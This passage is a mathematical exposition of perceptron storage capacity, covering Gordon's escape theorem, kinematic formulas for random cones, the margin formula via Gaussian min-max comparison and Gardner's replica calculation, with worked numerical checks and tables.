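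Below 2N, the condition of the theorem fails. A failed condition does not prove a hit, because the theorem only ever bounds the probability of a hit from above. The other half of the argument needs a second subspace that misses the orthant exactly when a classifier exists. A theorem of the alternative supplies one. It is due to Paul Gordan, a nineteenth-century German mathematician whose name differs from Gordon's by one letter. For any matrix Z, exactly one of the following is true:

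- some w makes every entry of Zw positive;
- some nonzero vector y with no negative entry satisfies Zᵀy = 0.

The second alternative means that a weighted average of the signed points equals the origin. In the earlier inseparable example, the three signed points sum to zero, so y = (1, 1, 1) satisfies it. If no weighted average equals the origin, the point w of the signed points' convex hull nearest the origin is nonzero. This w has a positive inner product with every signed point, so it is a classifier.

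The vectors y with Zᵀy = 0 form a random subspace of dimension P − N and codimension N. By Gordon's theorem, this subspace misses the orthant with high probability if √(P/2) is sufficiently below √N, which amounts to P < 2N. Gordan's theorem then implies that a classifier exists. In the limit of large N, the two applications of Gordon's theorem together cover every ratio P/N except 2, so the capacity is 2.

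The theorems also show that the probability of an exception falls exponentially with N at any fixed load α = P/N other than 2. With the sharper constants, the chance that no classifier exists is at most about exp(−(N/2)(1 − √(α/2))²) when α is below 2, and the chance that one exists is at most about exp(−(N/2)(√(α − 1) − √(α/2))²) when α is above 2.

### Hits need convexity

Passing to a second subspace works for every closed convex cone C that is not a subspace. If the orthogonal complement of L misses the polar cone of C, then L shares a ray with C. The complement has codimension d − k, and the polar cone has statistical dimension d − δ(C). Applying Gordon's theorem to the complement and the polar cone shows that L hits C with high probability when k is sufficiently below δ(C), while applying it directly to L and C shows that L misses C when k is sufficiently above δ(C). Amelunxen and colleagues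 remark that a polarity argument of this kind yields the missing half of the earlier results in compressed sensing. The orthant's polar cone is its mirror image, so the two calculations above look alike.

The converse fails for sets that are not convex. A finite set of many evenly spread points on the sphere can have a width close to √d, yet a random subspace of codimension 1 or more misses all of them with probability one. The width does not reflect the gaps between the points, because a set and its convex hull have the same width. Stojnic reused Gordon's comparison to prove that random subspaces hit sets described by a function f(x) ≤ 0, provided that swapping a certain minimum and maximum does not change the sign of the result. Convex problems usually have this property.

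The theorem as Gordon stated it can still yield a lower bound on the width of a nonconvex set. If random subspaces of codimension k reliably intersect the set, its width cannot be far below √k. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to measure the regions of input space that an image classifier confidently assigns to one class. Fort and colleagues passed random flat subspaces through a training image and searched each one by gradient descent for an image of the target class. In one trained network, with inputs of 3,072 numbers, subspaces of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach a class probability of 50 per cent. They conclude that the regions have effective dimensions above 3,000. The regions need not be convex, but Gordon's theorem still supports inferring a large width from successful searches, while failed searches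 would have been much less informative.

### The approximate kinematic formula

Gordon's theorem concerns a subspace and a set. Amelunxen and colleagues take two convex cones C and K in d dimensions, hold C fixed and rotate K at random. For any tolerance η between 0 and 1, their approximate kinematic formula has two parts:

- if δ(C) + δ(K) ≤ d − √(8 log(4/η) d), the cones share a ray with probability at most η;
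- if δ(C) + δ(K) ≥ d + √(8 log(4/η) d), they share a ray with probability at least 1 − η.

The logarithm is natural. For η = 0.01 the error term is just under 7√d, so in 10,000 dimensions the cones meet with probability at least 0.99 if their statistical dimensions add up to 10,700, and with probability at most 0.01 if they add up to 9,300.

In the plane, we can check the threshold by hand. Two wedges of angles β and γ cut two arcs from the unit circle, and after a random rotation the arcs overlap with probability (β + γ)/2π. The wedges' statistical dimensions sum to 1 + (β + γ)/π. This equals 2, the dimension of the plane, exactly when the angles sum to 180 degrees, and the probability is then one half. The 72-degree and 108-degree wedges from the earlier example are one such pair.

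The proof starts from the exact kinematic formula and uses the random dimensions of the previous section. Let V_C be a random dimension drawn according to the intrinsic volumes of C, and let V_K be an independent one for K. The exact formula is an alternating sum that is awkward to work with, but Amelunxen and colleagues show that consecutive terms interlace in a way that traps the probability between two simple ones:

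Pr(V_C + V_K ≥ d + 1) ≤ Pr(the cones share a ray) ≤ Pr(V_C + V_K ≥ d).

Apart from a difference of one dimension, the cones thus behave like two subspaces in general position with random dimensions. The sum V_C + V_K has mean δ(C) + δ(K), and because intrinsic volumes concentrate, it rarely differs from that mean by more than a few multiples of √d. A bound on this deviation gives the error term in the formula.

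To find the capacity, let C be the positive orthant in d = P dimensions and K the range of Z. Their statistical dimensions are P/2 and N, so the threshold is P/2 + N = P, which gives P = 2N.

This derivation needs neither a second subspace nor a theorem of the alternative, since the formula already contains both directions. It also applies when neither cone is a subspace. Amelunxen and colleagues could use the comparison method to show that two general cones share only the origin, but they used the exact formula to show that two cones share a ray. However, the exact formula requires a random rotation, or something that behaves like one.

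### Weights confined to a cone

The capacity problem involves two general cones when only some weight vectors are allowed. Suppose w must lie in a convex cone K in N dimensions, for instance because all weights must be nonnegative. A classifier exists if the image ZK, the set of all Zw with w in K, enters the positive orthant. The exact kinematic formula does not apply because ZK is not a randomly rotated copy of K: the matrix Z distorts the cone and may also map it into a space of lower dimension.

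Han and Ren (2022), in *Gaussian random projections of convex cones*, prove that the image nevertheless meets or misses a fixed cone as a randomly rotated cone of statistical dimension min(δ(K), P) would. They use only comparison inequalities for Gaussian processes, so the method that began with Gordon now covers both halves for two general cones. Their theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it cannot give numerical guarantees like those below.

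Adding the dimensions as before gives the threshold δ(K) + P/2 = P, so the classifier can separate about 2δ(K) random points. Han and Ren state this as a result about logistic regression, which fits a weight vector by maximising the likelihood of the observed labels. If some allowed weight vector separates the data, lengthening it always raises the likelihood, so no maximum exists. They show that, for Gaussian inputs and labels independent of the inputs, with high probability the maximum exists when P is well above 2δ(K) and does not exist when P is well below it.

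With no restriction on the weights, δ(K) = N and the threshold is again 2N. Requiring nonnegative weights restricts them to an orthant, which has statistical dimension N/2, so the capacity drops from 2 to 1. Requiring the weights to be in increasing order lowers the threshold much further. For N = 100, the cone of increasing weight vectors has a statistical dimension of about 5.2, which puts the threshold near 10 points instead of 200, although the transition is broad for such a small cone.

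### How tight are the guarantees?

Cover's count gives the exact probability of separability at any finite N, so it can serve as a test of the error terms. Take N = 100 and ask for 95 per cent confidence, so that η = 0.05 and √(8 log(4/η)) is about 5.92. The kinematic formula guarantees that a random labelling is separable when

P/2 + 5.92√P ≤ 100,

which holds up to P = 88. It guarantees inseparability when P/2 − 5.92√P ≥ 100, which holds from P = 452. By Cover's count, the probability of separability stays at 95 per cent or more up to P = 178 and is at most 5 per cent from P = 225. The guaranteed transition region is therefore 364 points wide, against a true width of 47. The lower guarantee is weaker than a fact that needs no probability at all, since every labelling of up to N = 100 points in general position is separable.

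The other bounds lead to the following ranges at the same confidence.

| Method | Separable up to P = | Inseparable from P = |
|---|---|---|
| Escape theorem, constants of Gordon | 3 | 1,217 |
| Escape theorem, constants of Bandeira and colleagues | 113 | 341 |
| Approximate kinematic formula | 88 | 452 |
| Finer version of the formula for a subspace | 81 | 408 |
| Exact formula with the tail bound of McCoy and Tropp | 132 | 299 |
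| Cover's exact count | 178 | 225 |

The finer version, also by Amelunxen and colleagues, has an error that depends on the smaller of δ(C) and d − δ(C) instead of on d. It is much better for very small and very large cones, but the orthant has δ(C) = d/2, exactly between them. For the orthant at N = 100, the escape theorem with its sharper constants has a smaller error than both versions. Bandeira and colleagues had pointed out that the escape theorem has the smaller error when the cone's width is well below √d, and this remains true here even though the orthant's width is about 0.7√d.

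None of this looseness comes from the geometry. When one of the two cones is a subspace of codimension m and the other, C, is not a subspace, the exact kinematic formula reduces to the Crofton formula:

Pr(they share a ray) = 2 · (v_{m+1} + v_{m+3} + v_{m+5} + …),

where the v's are the intrinsic volumes of C. For the orthant, v_k is (P choose k)/2^P, and the range of Z has m = P − N. Since (P choose k) = (P choose P−k), the probability becomes

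2 · { (P choose N−1) + (P choose N−3) + … } / 2^P.

Pascal's rule splits (P choose N−1) into (P−1 choose N−1) + (P−1 choose N−2), and the later terms split in the same way. The terms in braces therefore add up to (P−1 choose 0) + … + (P−1 choose N−1), and the result is Cover's count C(P, N) divided by 2^P. For P = 4 and N = 2, the only term in braces is (4 choose 1) = 4, which gives 8/16 = 1/2.

The interlacing step also loses very little. At P = 200 and N = 100 it bounds the probability between 47.2 and 52.8 per cent, and the exact value is 50 per cent. Almost all of the loss comes from the final step, which replaces the distribution of the random dimension with a tail bound that must hold for every convex cone. For the orthant this distribution is binomial, and a normal approximation gives P/2 + 0.82√P ≤ N as the approximate 95 per cent condition. The formula has 5.92 in place of 0.82,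 which is about seven times as large.

Such a factor does not move the threshold, and it matters less as N grows because the error is of order √P while the threshold is of order P. At N = 10,000 the kinematic formula guarantees separability up to a load of 1.84 and inseparability from 2.17, and at N = 1,000,000 the two loads are 1.98 and 2.02. The formula's location for the transition is sharp, but its guaranteed error is loose enough that it needs about fifty times as many dimensions as Cover's count to locate the transition as precisely. For 95 per cent confidence at a load of 1.8, Cover's count requires N to be about 120 and the kinematic formula about 6,300. The escape theorem requires about 2,300 with the sharper constants and 29,000 with the original ones.

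### Thresholds without an exact count

The orthant is unusual because its intrinsic volumes are simple enough for such a check. Amelunxen and colleagues built their formula for compressed sensing, where the intrinsic volumes of the relevant cones are harder to work with. The random subspace there is the null space of the measurement matrix, and its codimension is the number of measurements. The threshold number of measurements is therefore the statistical dimension of the cone that this subspace must miss. It is about 61 in the earlier example of a vector with 10 nonzero entries out of 1,000.

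Simulations support the predicted thresholds even in dimensions where the guarantees are weak. For vectors with 100 entries, Amelunxen and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of sparsity and number of measurements, and the predicted threshold almost coincided with the curve of 50 per cent success. They also tested whether m random linear equations in 396 unknowns have a solution inside a given cone. The theory predicts a solution when m is below the cone's statistical dimension. They used a circular cone and two products of smaller circular cones, with statistical dimensions of 66.67, 51.00 and 35.50. The fitted 50 per cent points were 66.88, 51.70 and 36.06, so the largest error was 0.7 equations. By comparison, the general error term for d = 396 at 95 per cent confidence is about 118 equations, more than any of the three thresholds.

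Bandeira and colleagues tested the same prediction on a problem closer to classification, asking when two disjoint convex sets remain disjoint, and so linearly separable, after a random projection from d dimensions to k. The projections overlap exactly when some difference x − y, with x in one set and y in the other, lies in the null space of the projection. The sets therefore remain disjoint when this null space, a random subspace of codimension k, misses the cone generated by these differences.

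For two balls of radii r₁ and r₂ whose centres are a distance D apart, the cone is circular, and its half-angle θ satisfies sin θ = (r₁ + r₂)/D. Its statistical dimension is about d sin²θ, so the balls typically remain separable in about d(r₁ + r₂)²/D² dimensions. Doubling D cuts this number to a quarter. In 100 dimensions, Bandeira and colleagues drew 100 random matrices for each combination of angle and k. The observed transition followed the curve d sin²θ + cos 2θ, which is the cone's corrected statistical dimension.

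## Capacity with a margin, by Gordon's comparison and by replicas

The capacity of 2 allows classifiers that pass arbitrarily close to the points they separate, so a slight disturbance of an input can flip its label. A positive margin κ prevents this. Gardner wanted a margin because she studied networks that store patterns as fixed points of their dynamics. In these networks, each neuron's incoming weights form a linear classifier that must reproduce the neuron's own state. Without a margin, a stored pattern is still a fixed point, but the network may fail to return to it from a slightly altered state. As Stojnic explains in *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013), a positive margin is the usual way to give each pattern a basin of attraction.

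Let w have length one, and let the entries of the P points be independent standard Gaussian variables. The inner product of a fixed w with a random point is then a standard normal variable, so κ is measured in standard deviations. Gardner's convention, in which w has squared length N and the inner product is divided by √N, gives the same κ. The points have length about √N. In 10,000 dimensions, a margin of 1 means that points of length about 100 must lie at least 1 from the hyperplane, which is an angle of just over half a degree. This margin reduces the capacity to about a quarter of its value at κ = 0.

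### Why the cone argument fails

As before, Z is the matrix whose rows are the signed points. A classifier with margin κ is a unit vector w for which every entry of Zw is at least κ. At κ = 0 the length of w did not matter, so the problem reduced to whether a subspace meets an orthant. With a margin the length is fixed, and the problem is whether the image of the unit sphere under Z, an ellipsoid in P-dimensional space, meets the shifted orthant where every entry is at least κ. These sets are not cones, so they have no statistical dimension.

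Adding a coordinate t lets us state the problem in terms of cones again. The pairs (w, t) with ‖w‖ ≤ t form a circular cone, and the requirement becomes that Zw − κt**1** has no negative entry, where **1** is the vector of P ones. But the last column of the enlarged matrix is constant, so the matrix's range has a preferred direction. The kinematic formula requires a random rotation, and Han and Ren's theorem on images of cones requires a fully Gaussian matrix, so neither applies.

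Gordon's comparison inequality does not need cones. To use it, Stojnic writes the margin requirement as a min-max problem with one nonnegative multiplier for each point:

ξ = min over unit w of max over unit λ ≥ 0 of { κ λ·**1** − λ·Zw }.

For a given w, the entries of κ**1** − Zw are the amounts by which the points fall short of the margin. If any entry is positive, the best λ is nonzero only on the positive entries, and the maximum is the length of the positive part. If none is positive, the best λ has all its weight on the tightest constraint, and the maximum is zero or negative. A classifier with margin κ therefore exists exactly when ξ ≤ 0.

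In the earlier example with three points in the plane, w = (1, 0) gives the inner products 2, 1 and 1. For κ = 1 the shortfalls are −1, 0 and 0, so the maximum over λ is 0 and w achieves the required margin. For κ = 1.5 the shortfalls are −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the maximum is √0.5, about 0.71. No unit vector has a margin above 1, so ξ is positive for κ = 1.5.

### Gordon's min-max inequality

The comparison behind the escape theorem still works after adding a fixed function ψ(w, λ) to both processes, and κ λ·**1** is such a function. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, compare the values of two problems:

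- original: min over w of max over λ of { λ·Zw + ψ(w, λ) };
- simple: min over w of max over λ of { ‖w‖ g·λ + ‖λ‖ h·w + ψ(w, λ) }.

Here g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors with P and N entries. They replace a matrix with PN entries. If w and λ range over closed, bounded sets and ψ is continuous, then for every number c

Pr(original < c) ≤ 2 · Pr(simple ≤ c).

So if the simple problem almost never falls below a value, the original almost never does either. The factor of 2 comes from an extra term γ‖w‖‖λ‖, which is added to the original problem to make the variances match for Gordon's comparison. Here γ is an independent standard normal variable. Half the time γ is negative, and the extra term can then only lower the min-max. The modified problem therefore falls below c at least half as often as the original does.

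### The margin formula

For the margin problem, ψ = κ λ·**1** and both vectors have length one. The sign in front of λ·Zw makes no difference, because Z and −Z have the same distribution. The simple problem then splits into two parts:

1. The minimum of h·w over unit vectors w is −‖h‖.
2. The maximum of (g + κ**1**)·λ over unit vectors λ with no negative entry is ‖(g + κ**1**)₊‖, where the subscript + replaces negative entries with zero. This needs at least one positive entry, which is almost certain when P is large.

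The value of the simple problem is therefore ‖(g + κ**1**)₊‖ − ‖h‖. The squared length of h is close to N. The squared length of (g + κ**1**)₊ is a sum of P independent terms, each with mean

f(κ) = E[ (g + κ)₊² ],

where g now stands for a single standard normal variable. For P = αN, the value is close to √N · (√(αf(κ)) − 1). If αf(κ) > 1, this is positive and of order √N, so by Gordon's inequality ξ is positive with high probability and no classifier with margin κ exists. The capacity is at most 1/f(κ).

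An explicit formula for f follows from expanding the square under the integral. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The variable g + κ is positive when g > −κ, so

f(κ) = ∫ z² φ(z) dz + 2κ ∫ z φ(z) dz + κ² ∫ φ(z) dz,

with all three integrals running from −κ to infinity. The last integral is Φ(κ). The middle one is φ(κ), because −φ is an antiderivative of zφ. Integration by parts gives Φ(κ) − κφ(κ) for the remaining one. The sum is

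1/α = f(κ) = (1 + κ²) Φ(κ) + κ φ(κ).

So far we have shown only that this formula is an upper bound on the capacity, but it is exact for κ ≥ 0. It gives the following values.

| Margin κ | 1/α | Capacity α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.585 | 1.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.733 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.040 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.925 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 3.227 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 4.994 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 10.000 | 0.10 |

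The capacity falls fastest near κ = 0, by about 3.2 per unit of κ, and a margin of half a standard deviation reduces it by more than half. For large κ nearly every g + κ is positive, so the subscript + hardly matters and the capacity is close to 1/(1 + κ²). Read in the other direction, the table shows the largest margin available at a given load, which is about 0.47 when there are as many points as dimensions and about 1.03 when there are half as many points.

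The formula also extends the earlier calculation with statistical dimension. At κ = 0, g₊ is the projection of g onto the positive orthant, and its squared length averages P/2. For κ > 0, ‖(g + κ**1**)₊‖ is the distance from g to the shifted orthant of vectors with no entry above −κ. The capacity is the load at which the average squared distance to this set equals N.

### Where convexity enters

Gordon's inequality bounds ξ from below, which can only rule classifiers out. The calculation does not use the sign of κ, so the upper bound on the capacity also holds for negative margins, although it may not be exact there. Proving that classifiers exist below the bound requires a second min-max problem, and this step does need κ ≥ 0.

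The largest margin equals the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the signed points, as long as the hull does not contain the origin. In the three-point example, the signed points are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1). The point of their hull nearest the origin is (1, 0), at distance 1, so the largest margin is 1. In general, the largest margin is found by taking the smallest value of w·p over points p in the hull, then maximising it over all w of length at most one. The hull and the unit ball are both convex, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped. For a fixed p, the largest value of w·p is ‖p‖, so the largest margin is the minimum of ‖p‖ over the hull, which is the hull's distance from the origin.

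This argument uses the ball, whereas the margin problem requires w to lie on the sphere. If some w in the ball has a positive margin, scaling it up to length one can only increase the margin, so the two problems have the same answer. If the hull contains the origin in its interior, the answers differ, because the best w in the ball is the zero vector, with margin 0, while every w on the sphere has a negative margin. For κ < 0, the zero vector always satisfies the problem on the ball, so the existence of a solution there does not determine whether one exists on the sphere.

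For κ > 0, then, a classifier with margin κ exists exactly when every point of the hull is at least κ from the origin. Since a point of the hull is a weighted average Zᵀλ/(λ·**1**), this condition reads

‖Zᵀλ‖ ≥ κ λ·**1** for every λ with no negative entry.

At κ = 0 the inequality must be strict for nonzero λ, and the condition is the one in Gordan's theorem of the alternative. Because ‖Zᵀλ‖ is the maximum of λ·Zw over unit w, the condition again involves a min-max, but with the minimum over λ and the maximum over w. Gordon's inequality replaces it with a simple problem whose value is ‖h‖ − ‖(κ**1** − g)₊‖. Since g and −g have the same distribution, this value is distributed as the negative of the earlier one. It is positive with high probability when αf(κ) < 1, so classifiers exist up to a load of 1/f(κ). The upper bound is therefore the capacity.

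### The convex Gaussian min-max theorem

Thrampoulidis and colleagues turned this two-sided argument into a general theorem, building on Stojnic's work. Suppose that the sets for w and λ are both convex, and that ψ is convex in w and concave in λ. Then the reverse bound also holds:

Pr(original > c) ≤ 2 · Pr(simple ≥ c).

The proof has three steps:

1. Convexity allows the minimum and maximum in the original problem to change places without affecting its value.
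2. A change of sign turns the resulting max-min into a min-max with the roles of w and λ exchanged, and Gordon's inequality applies to it.
3. This leads to the simple problem with its minimum and maximum in the wrong order. A max-min never exceeds the corresponding min-max, so restoring the order preserves the bound.

Only the original problem has to be convex. The simple problem usually is not, because ‖w‖ g·λ is concave in w whenever g·λ is negative. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the proof works whenever the exchange in the first step is valid.

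Together the two bounds imply that the value of the original problem concentrates around the same point as the value of the simple one. In every dimension, if w has length at most R and λ has length at most S, the chance that the original value differs by more than t from the mean of the simple one is at most 4 exp(−t²/(4R²S²)). The theorem does not cover the unit sphere directly because the sphere is not convex, so the argument for the margin problem goes through the unit ball.

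The theorem can also locate the minimiser. *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* (2026) gives the usual criterion. Suppose that, as the dimension grows, the minimum of the simple problem over all allowed w tends to a constant, and its minimum over the allowed w outside some open set tends to a strictly larger constant. Then the minimiser of the original problem lies in that set with probability tending to one. With a suitable choice of set, this can determine the length of a fitted weight vector or its angle to a given direction, and hence its error rate on new data. *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification* (2023) lists max-margin classifiers, regularised logistic regression and adversarial training among the applications.

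### Gardner's volume of solutions

Gardner derived the margin formula from the volume of solutions 25 years before Stojnic. Let V be the fraction of weight vectors on the sphere that satisfy the margin for every point.

A fixed w gives a random point the required margin with probability Φ(−κ), so the average of V over random data is Φ(−κ)^P. At κ = 0 this is 2^(−P), which has no transition at P = 2N because rare data sets with unusually large solution regions dominate the average. The quantity (log V)/N is more informative because it is nearly the same for almost every data set when N is large, but averaging a logarithm directly is difficult.

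The replica trick starts from the identity

log V = limit of (Vⁿ − 1)/n as n tends to 0.

For a whole number n, Vⁿ is the probability that n independent random weight vectors, called replicas, all satisfy every constraint of the same data set. The average of Vⁿ over data sets is tractable. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) calculates it with auxiliary integrals. The steps below describe the calculation in terms of probabilities.

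1. Hold the n replicas fixed and average over the data. The P points are independent, so the average is p^P, where p is the probability that one random point has an inner product of at least κ with every replica.
2. These n inner products are jointly Gaussian with variance one. The covariance of any two of them is the inner product of the two replicas, called their overlap. The replicas therefore influence p only through the n × n matrix Q of their overlaps.
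3. Random replicas have the overlap matrix Q with a probability density of order (det Q)^(N/2). For large N, the average of Vⁿ is therefore about exp(N·M), where M is the maximum over Q of ½ log det Q + α log p(Q).
4. Assume that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap q. This is the replica-symmetric assumption. Then let n tend to zero, even though the calculation made sense only for whole numbers.

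With equal overlaps, each inner product is a sum √q·u + √(1−q)·z, where the standard normal variable u is common to all replicas and each replica has its own z. Given u, the n constraints are independent, so p is the average over u of an nth power. The limit n → 0 then leads to

(1/N) E[log V] → min over q of { ½ log(1−q) + q/(2(1−q)) + α E[ log Φ(−(κ + √q·u)/√(1−q)) ] }.

The maximum over Q has turned into a minimum over q. Physicists explain this by noting that the number of replica pairs, n(n−1)/2, is negative for n between 0 and 1.

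### The overlap at capacity

The minimising q is the typical inner product of two solutions drawn at random for the same data. With no data, two solutions are just random unit vectors, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so q = 0. Malatesta shows that solutions move closer together as the load grows, and as the margin grows at a fixed load. At capacity q reaches 1, so the solutions have shrunk to a single direction.

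Let ε = 1 − q be small. The first two terms in braces are then close to 1/(2ε) + ½ log ε. In the last term, the argument of Φ is −(κ + u)/√ε to leading order. If u < −κ, this is a large positive number and the logarithm is nearly zero. If u > −κ, it is a large negative number, and the logarithm of the normal tail is about −(κ + u)²/(2ε). Averaging over u gives −f(κ)/(2ε), with the same f as before, so the leading part of the whole expression is

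(1 − αf(κ)) / (2ε).

When αf(κ) < 1, this expression grows without limit as q approaches 1, so the minimum lies at some q below 1 and the log-volume is finite. When αf(κ) > 1, the expression falls to minus infinity and no solutions remain. The transition is at 1/α = f(κ), exactly as in Gordon's comparison. In both calculations, the average of (g + κ)₊² measures a shortfall. In Gordon's, it gives the squared distance that a random vector of P entries must move to reach the margin. In Gardner's, it determines how much the constraints reduce the log-volume when all solutions have nearly the same direction.

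### The proofs

The replica argument has two weak points. It goes from whole numbers n to n = 0, and it assumes that all overlaps are equal. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, removed the first by deriving Gardner's result without replicas, using the cavity method, which examines how a large system responds when one component is added. His derivation also clarified what replica symmetry means physically, but it was still not a proof.

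In *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved the capacity and the log-volume formula for every load and every κ ≥ 0. Each entry of their data points is +1 or −1 with equal probability, rather than Gaussian. A finite data set can contain two contradictory points, which makes V zero even at low load, so they cut the logarithm off at a large negative multiple of N before averaging.

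The first of the proof's three parts derives replica symmetry from convexity. If κ ≥ 0, the constraints confine the weights to an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem limits how the volumes of parallel slices through a convex body can vary, so a random solution, scaled to length √N, fluctuates by only a bounded amount in any fixed direction. The overlap of two random solutions is therefore nearly constant, as the replica-symmetric assumption requires. If the region had several separate clusters, two solutions from the same cluster could instead have a larger overlap than two from different clusters.

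The second part replaces the hard constraints with smooth penalties and derives the equation for q with a rigorous version of the cavity method. The third part removes the smoothing. This was technically the hardest part, which Shcherbina and Tirozzi had not expected. An upper bound on the volume is easy, but the lower bound is difficult because the problems with smooth penalties and hard constraints allow different sets of weight vectors, which rules out the usual ways of comparing them.

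Stojnic's derivation, which uses the two applications of Gordon's inequality described above, is much shorter but proves only the capacity. It assumes Gaussian inputs, but Stojnic points out that standard replacement arguments, which exchange one random entry at a time, extend the result to many other distributions, including entries of ±1.

He also treats a case of Gardner's in which the labels and the input entries are both +1 with probability (1 + m)/2. All inputs then have mean m, so a weight vector whose entries sum to v shifts every projection by vm. This acts like a threshold that helps points with the more common label and hurts the others. The predicted capacity follows from

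1/α = min over v of { ((1+m)/2) · f((κ − vm)/√(1−m²)) + ((1−m)/2) · f((κ + vm)/√(1−m²)) },

and it increases with m. The comparison proves that this is an upper bound for every κ. Stojnic's proof of equality works only when κ ≥ vm at the best v, so that neither of the two adjusted margins is negative.

### A derivation from the optimality conditions

Clark and Sompolinsky (2024) reach the same formula in a few lines in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* by examining the max-margin classifier instead of the volume of solutions. They scale the inputs to length one and look for the shortest w whose inner product with every signed point is at least 1. This w has squared length N/κ², where κ is the largest margin in the earlier units. The optimality conditions are that w is a sum of the signed points weighted by multipliers λ ≥ 0, and that a multiplier is positive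 only if its point lies exactly at the margin. Points with positive multipliers are called supporting points, or support vectors.

Take one signed point x with multiplier λ. Its inner product with w is λ, from its own term in the sum, plus a contribution η from all the other points. Suppose for now that the multipliers are independent of the data. Then η is Gaussian with variance 1/κ². If η is at least 1, the other points already place x far enough on its correct side, and λ = 0. Otherwise λ must make up the difference. So λ = (1 − η)₊. Under the same assumption, the squared length of w divided by N is α times the average of λ². Setting this equal to 1/κ² gives

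1/α = κ² E[(1 − η)₊²] = E[(κ − z)₊²],

where z = κη is a standard normal variable. This is f(κ).

The answer is correct, but a second calculation shows that the assumption is false. The optimality conditions alone imply that the squared length of w is the sum of all the multipliers. With λ = (1 − η)₊, this gives a capacity of 0.92 at κ = 1 instead of 0.52. The multipliers are not independent of the data, because every point affects all of them.

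The cavity method accounts for the adjustment. Suppose a new point is added after w has been found for the others. Its inner product η with the old w is Gaussian, because the old w does not depend on the new point. If the new point needs a positive multiplier λ, it shifts w in its own direction, but the other multipliers readjust and undo part of the shift. Only a fraction S remains, so λ = (1 − η)₊/S. Adding a new input dimension instead of a new point shows that the squared length of w contains a factor S². The factors of S cancel, which is why the naive calculation gives the right capacity. Clark and Sompolinsky trace the cancellation to a symmetry of the problem, in which scaling all the multipliers by a common factor changes S but not which data are separable.

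S is needed to calculate other quantities, and it equals 1 minus the ratio of the number of supporting points to N. The fraction of points that are supporting is the probability that η < 1, which is Φ(κ). At κ = 1 the capacity is 0.52N points, of which 84 per cent, or 0.44N, are supporting, so S = 0.56. Dividing the multipliers by this S makes the second calculation give 0.52 as well. As κ tends to 0, the capacity tends to 2N points and the supporting fraction to one half, so the number of supporting points approaches N, the number of free weights, and S tends to 0.

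### Probabilities and volumes

The three approaches agree on the capacity but differ in what else they show. Gordon's comparison bounds probabilities at finite N, because w and λ have unit length and the concentration argument used for the escape theorem therefore still applies. Let D be the mean of ‖(g + κ**1**)₊‖ minus the mean of ‖h‖. If D is positive, a classifier with margin κ exists with probability at most exp(−D²/2). If D is negative and κ > 0, the same expression bounds the probability that none exists. For N = 1,000 and κ = 1, the capacity formula puts the transition near 520 points. The bounds show that, with probability at least 95 per cent, a classifier exists for up to 441 points and none exists from 604 points. Between those numbers, they establish neither outcome at the 95 per cent level.

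The replica formula doesn't give such probabilities, but it gives the exponential rate at which V shrinks with N below capacity. Neither Gordon's comparison nor Clark and Sompolinsky's derivation gives this rate, the latter because it follows only the max-margin solution. Mézard's earlier cavity calculation covered the whole solution region. Chung and colleagues later applied Gardner's volume calculation to whole classes of points.

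With no margin, the replica formula can be evaluated almost by hand at q = ½. Its last term contains log Φ(−u), which averages exactly −1 because Φ(−u) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Numerical integration of the condition for a minimum shows that q = ½ occurs at a load of about 0.84, where two random solutions are typically 60 degrees apart. The formula then gives a log-volume per dimension of ½ − ½ log 2 − 0.84, or about −0.69. For 84 points in 100 dimensions, solutions fill about 10⁻³⁰ of the sphere for a typical data set, while the average over data sets is 2⁻⁸⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁶.

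## Negative margins and binary weights, where the bound is not exact

Gordon's inequality can rule out classifiers within any set W of unit weight vectors. The earlier argument for the margin formula needs only one change: the smallest value of h·w over W has mean −ω(W), where the whole sphere gave about −√N. With f(κ) = E[(g + κ)₊²] as before, the result is

α ≤ ω(W)² / (N·f(κ)).

When W is the whole sphere, this bound is the margin formula. Whether the bound is also the capacity depends on the converse argument, which swaps a minimum and a maximum and so needs a convex set of weights. A set of unit vectors with more than one member is never convex, so the argument depends on whether we can enlarge W to a convex set without creating solutions when W has none.

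When κ > 0, we can turn a solution in the unit ball into one on the sphere by lengthening it. The same works for the unit vectors of a convex cone, since a lengthened vector stays in the cone. For example, restricting the weights to be nonnegative halves the squared width and therefore halves the capacity at every margin κ ≥ 0, from 0.52 to 0.26 at κ = 1.

Binary weights fail the test. If every weight must be +1/√N or −1/√N, the allowed vectors are the corners of a cube, and filling in the cube raises the capacity. At κ = 0, any solution on the sphere can be shrunk to fit inside the solid cube, so the solid cube has capacity 2, whereas the corners have capacity at most 1. Negative margins on the sphere also fail, because the zero vector is then always a solution in the ball. Proofs show that the bound is too high for binary weights at κ = 0 and for margins below about −0.62 on the sphere.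 Failing the test alone does not prove this, because the swap is sometimes valid without convexity.

### The width of the cube and a simple count

Physicists call the classifier with binary weights the Ising perceptron, after a model of magnets whose spins take two values. The corner with the largest inner product with g is the one whose signs match those of g, and that inner product is the sum of the |gᵢ| divided by √N. Since |gᵢ| averages √(2/π), the width is √(2N/π), and the bound is

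α ≤ 2 / (π·f(κ)).

At κ = 0 this is 4/π, or about 1.27. Gardner and Derrida had obtained the same number from a replica-symmetric calculation. Stojnic (2023), in *Binary perceptrons capacity via fully lifted random duality theory*, writes that it was clearly only an upper bound, because a simple counting argument gives a smaller one.

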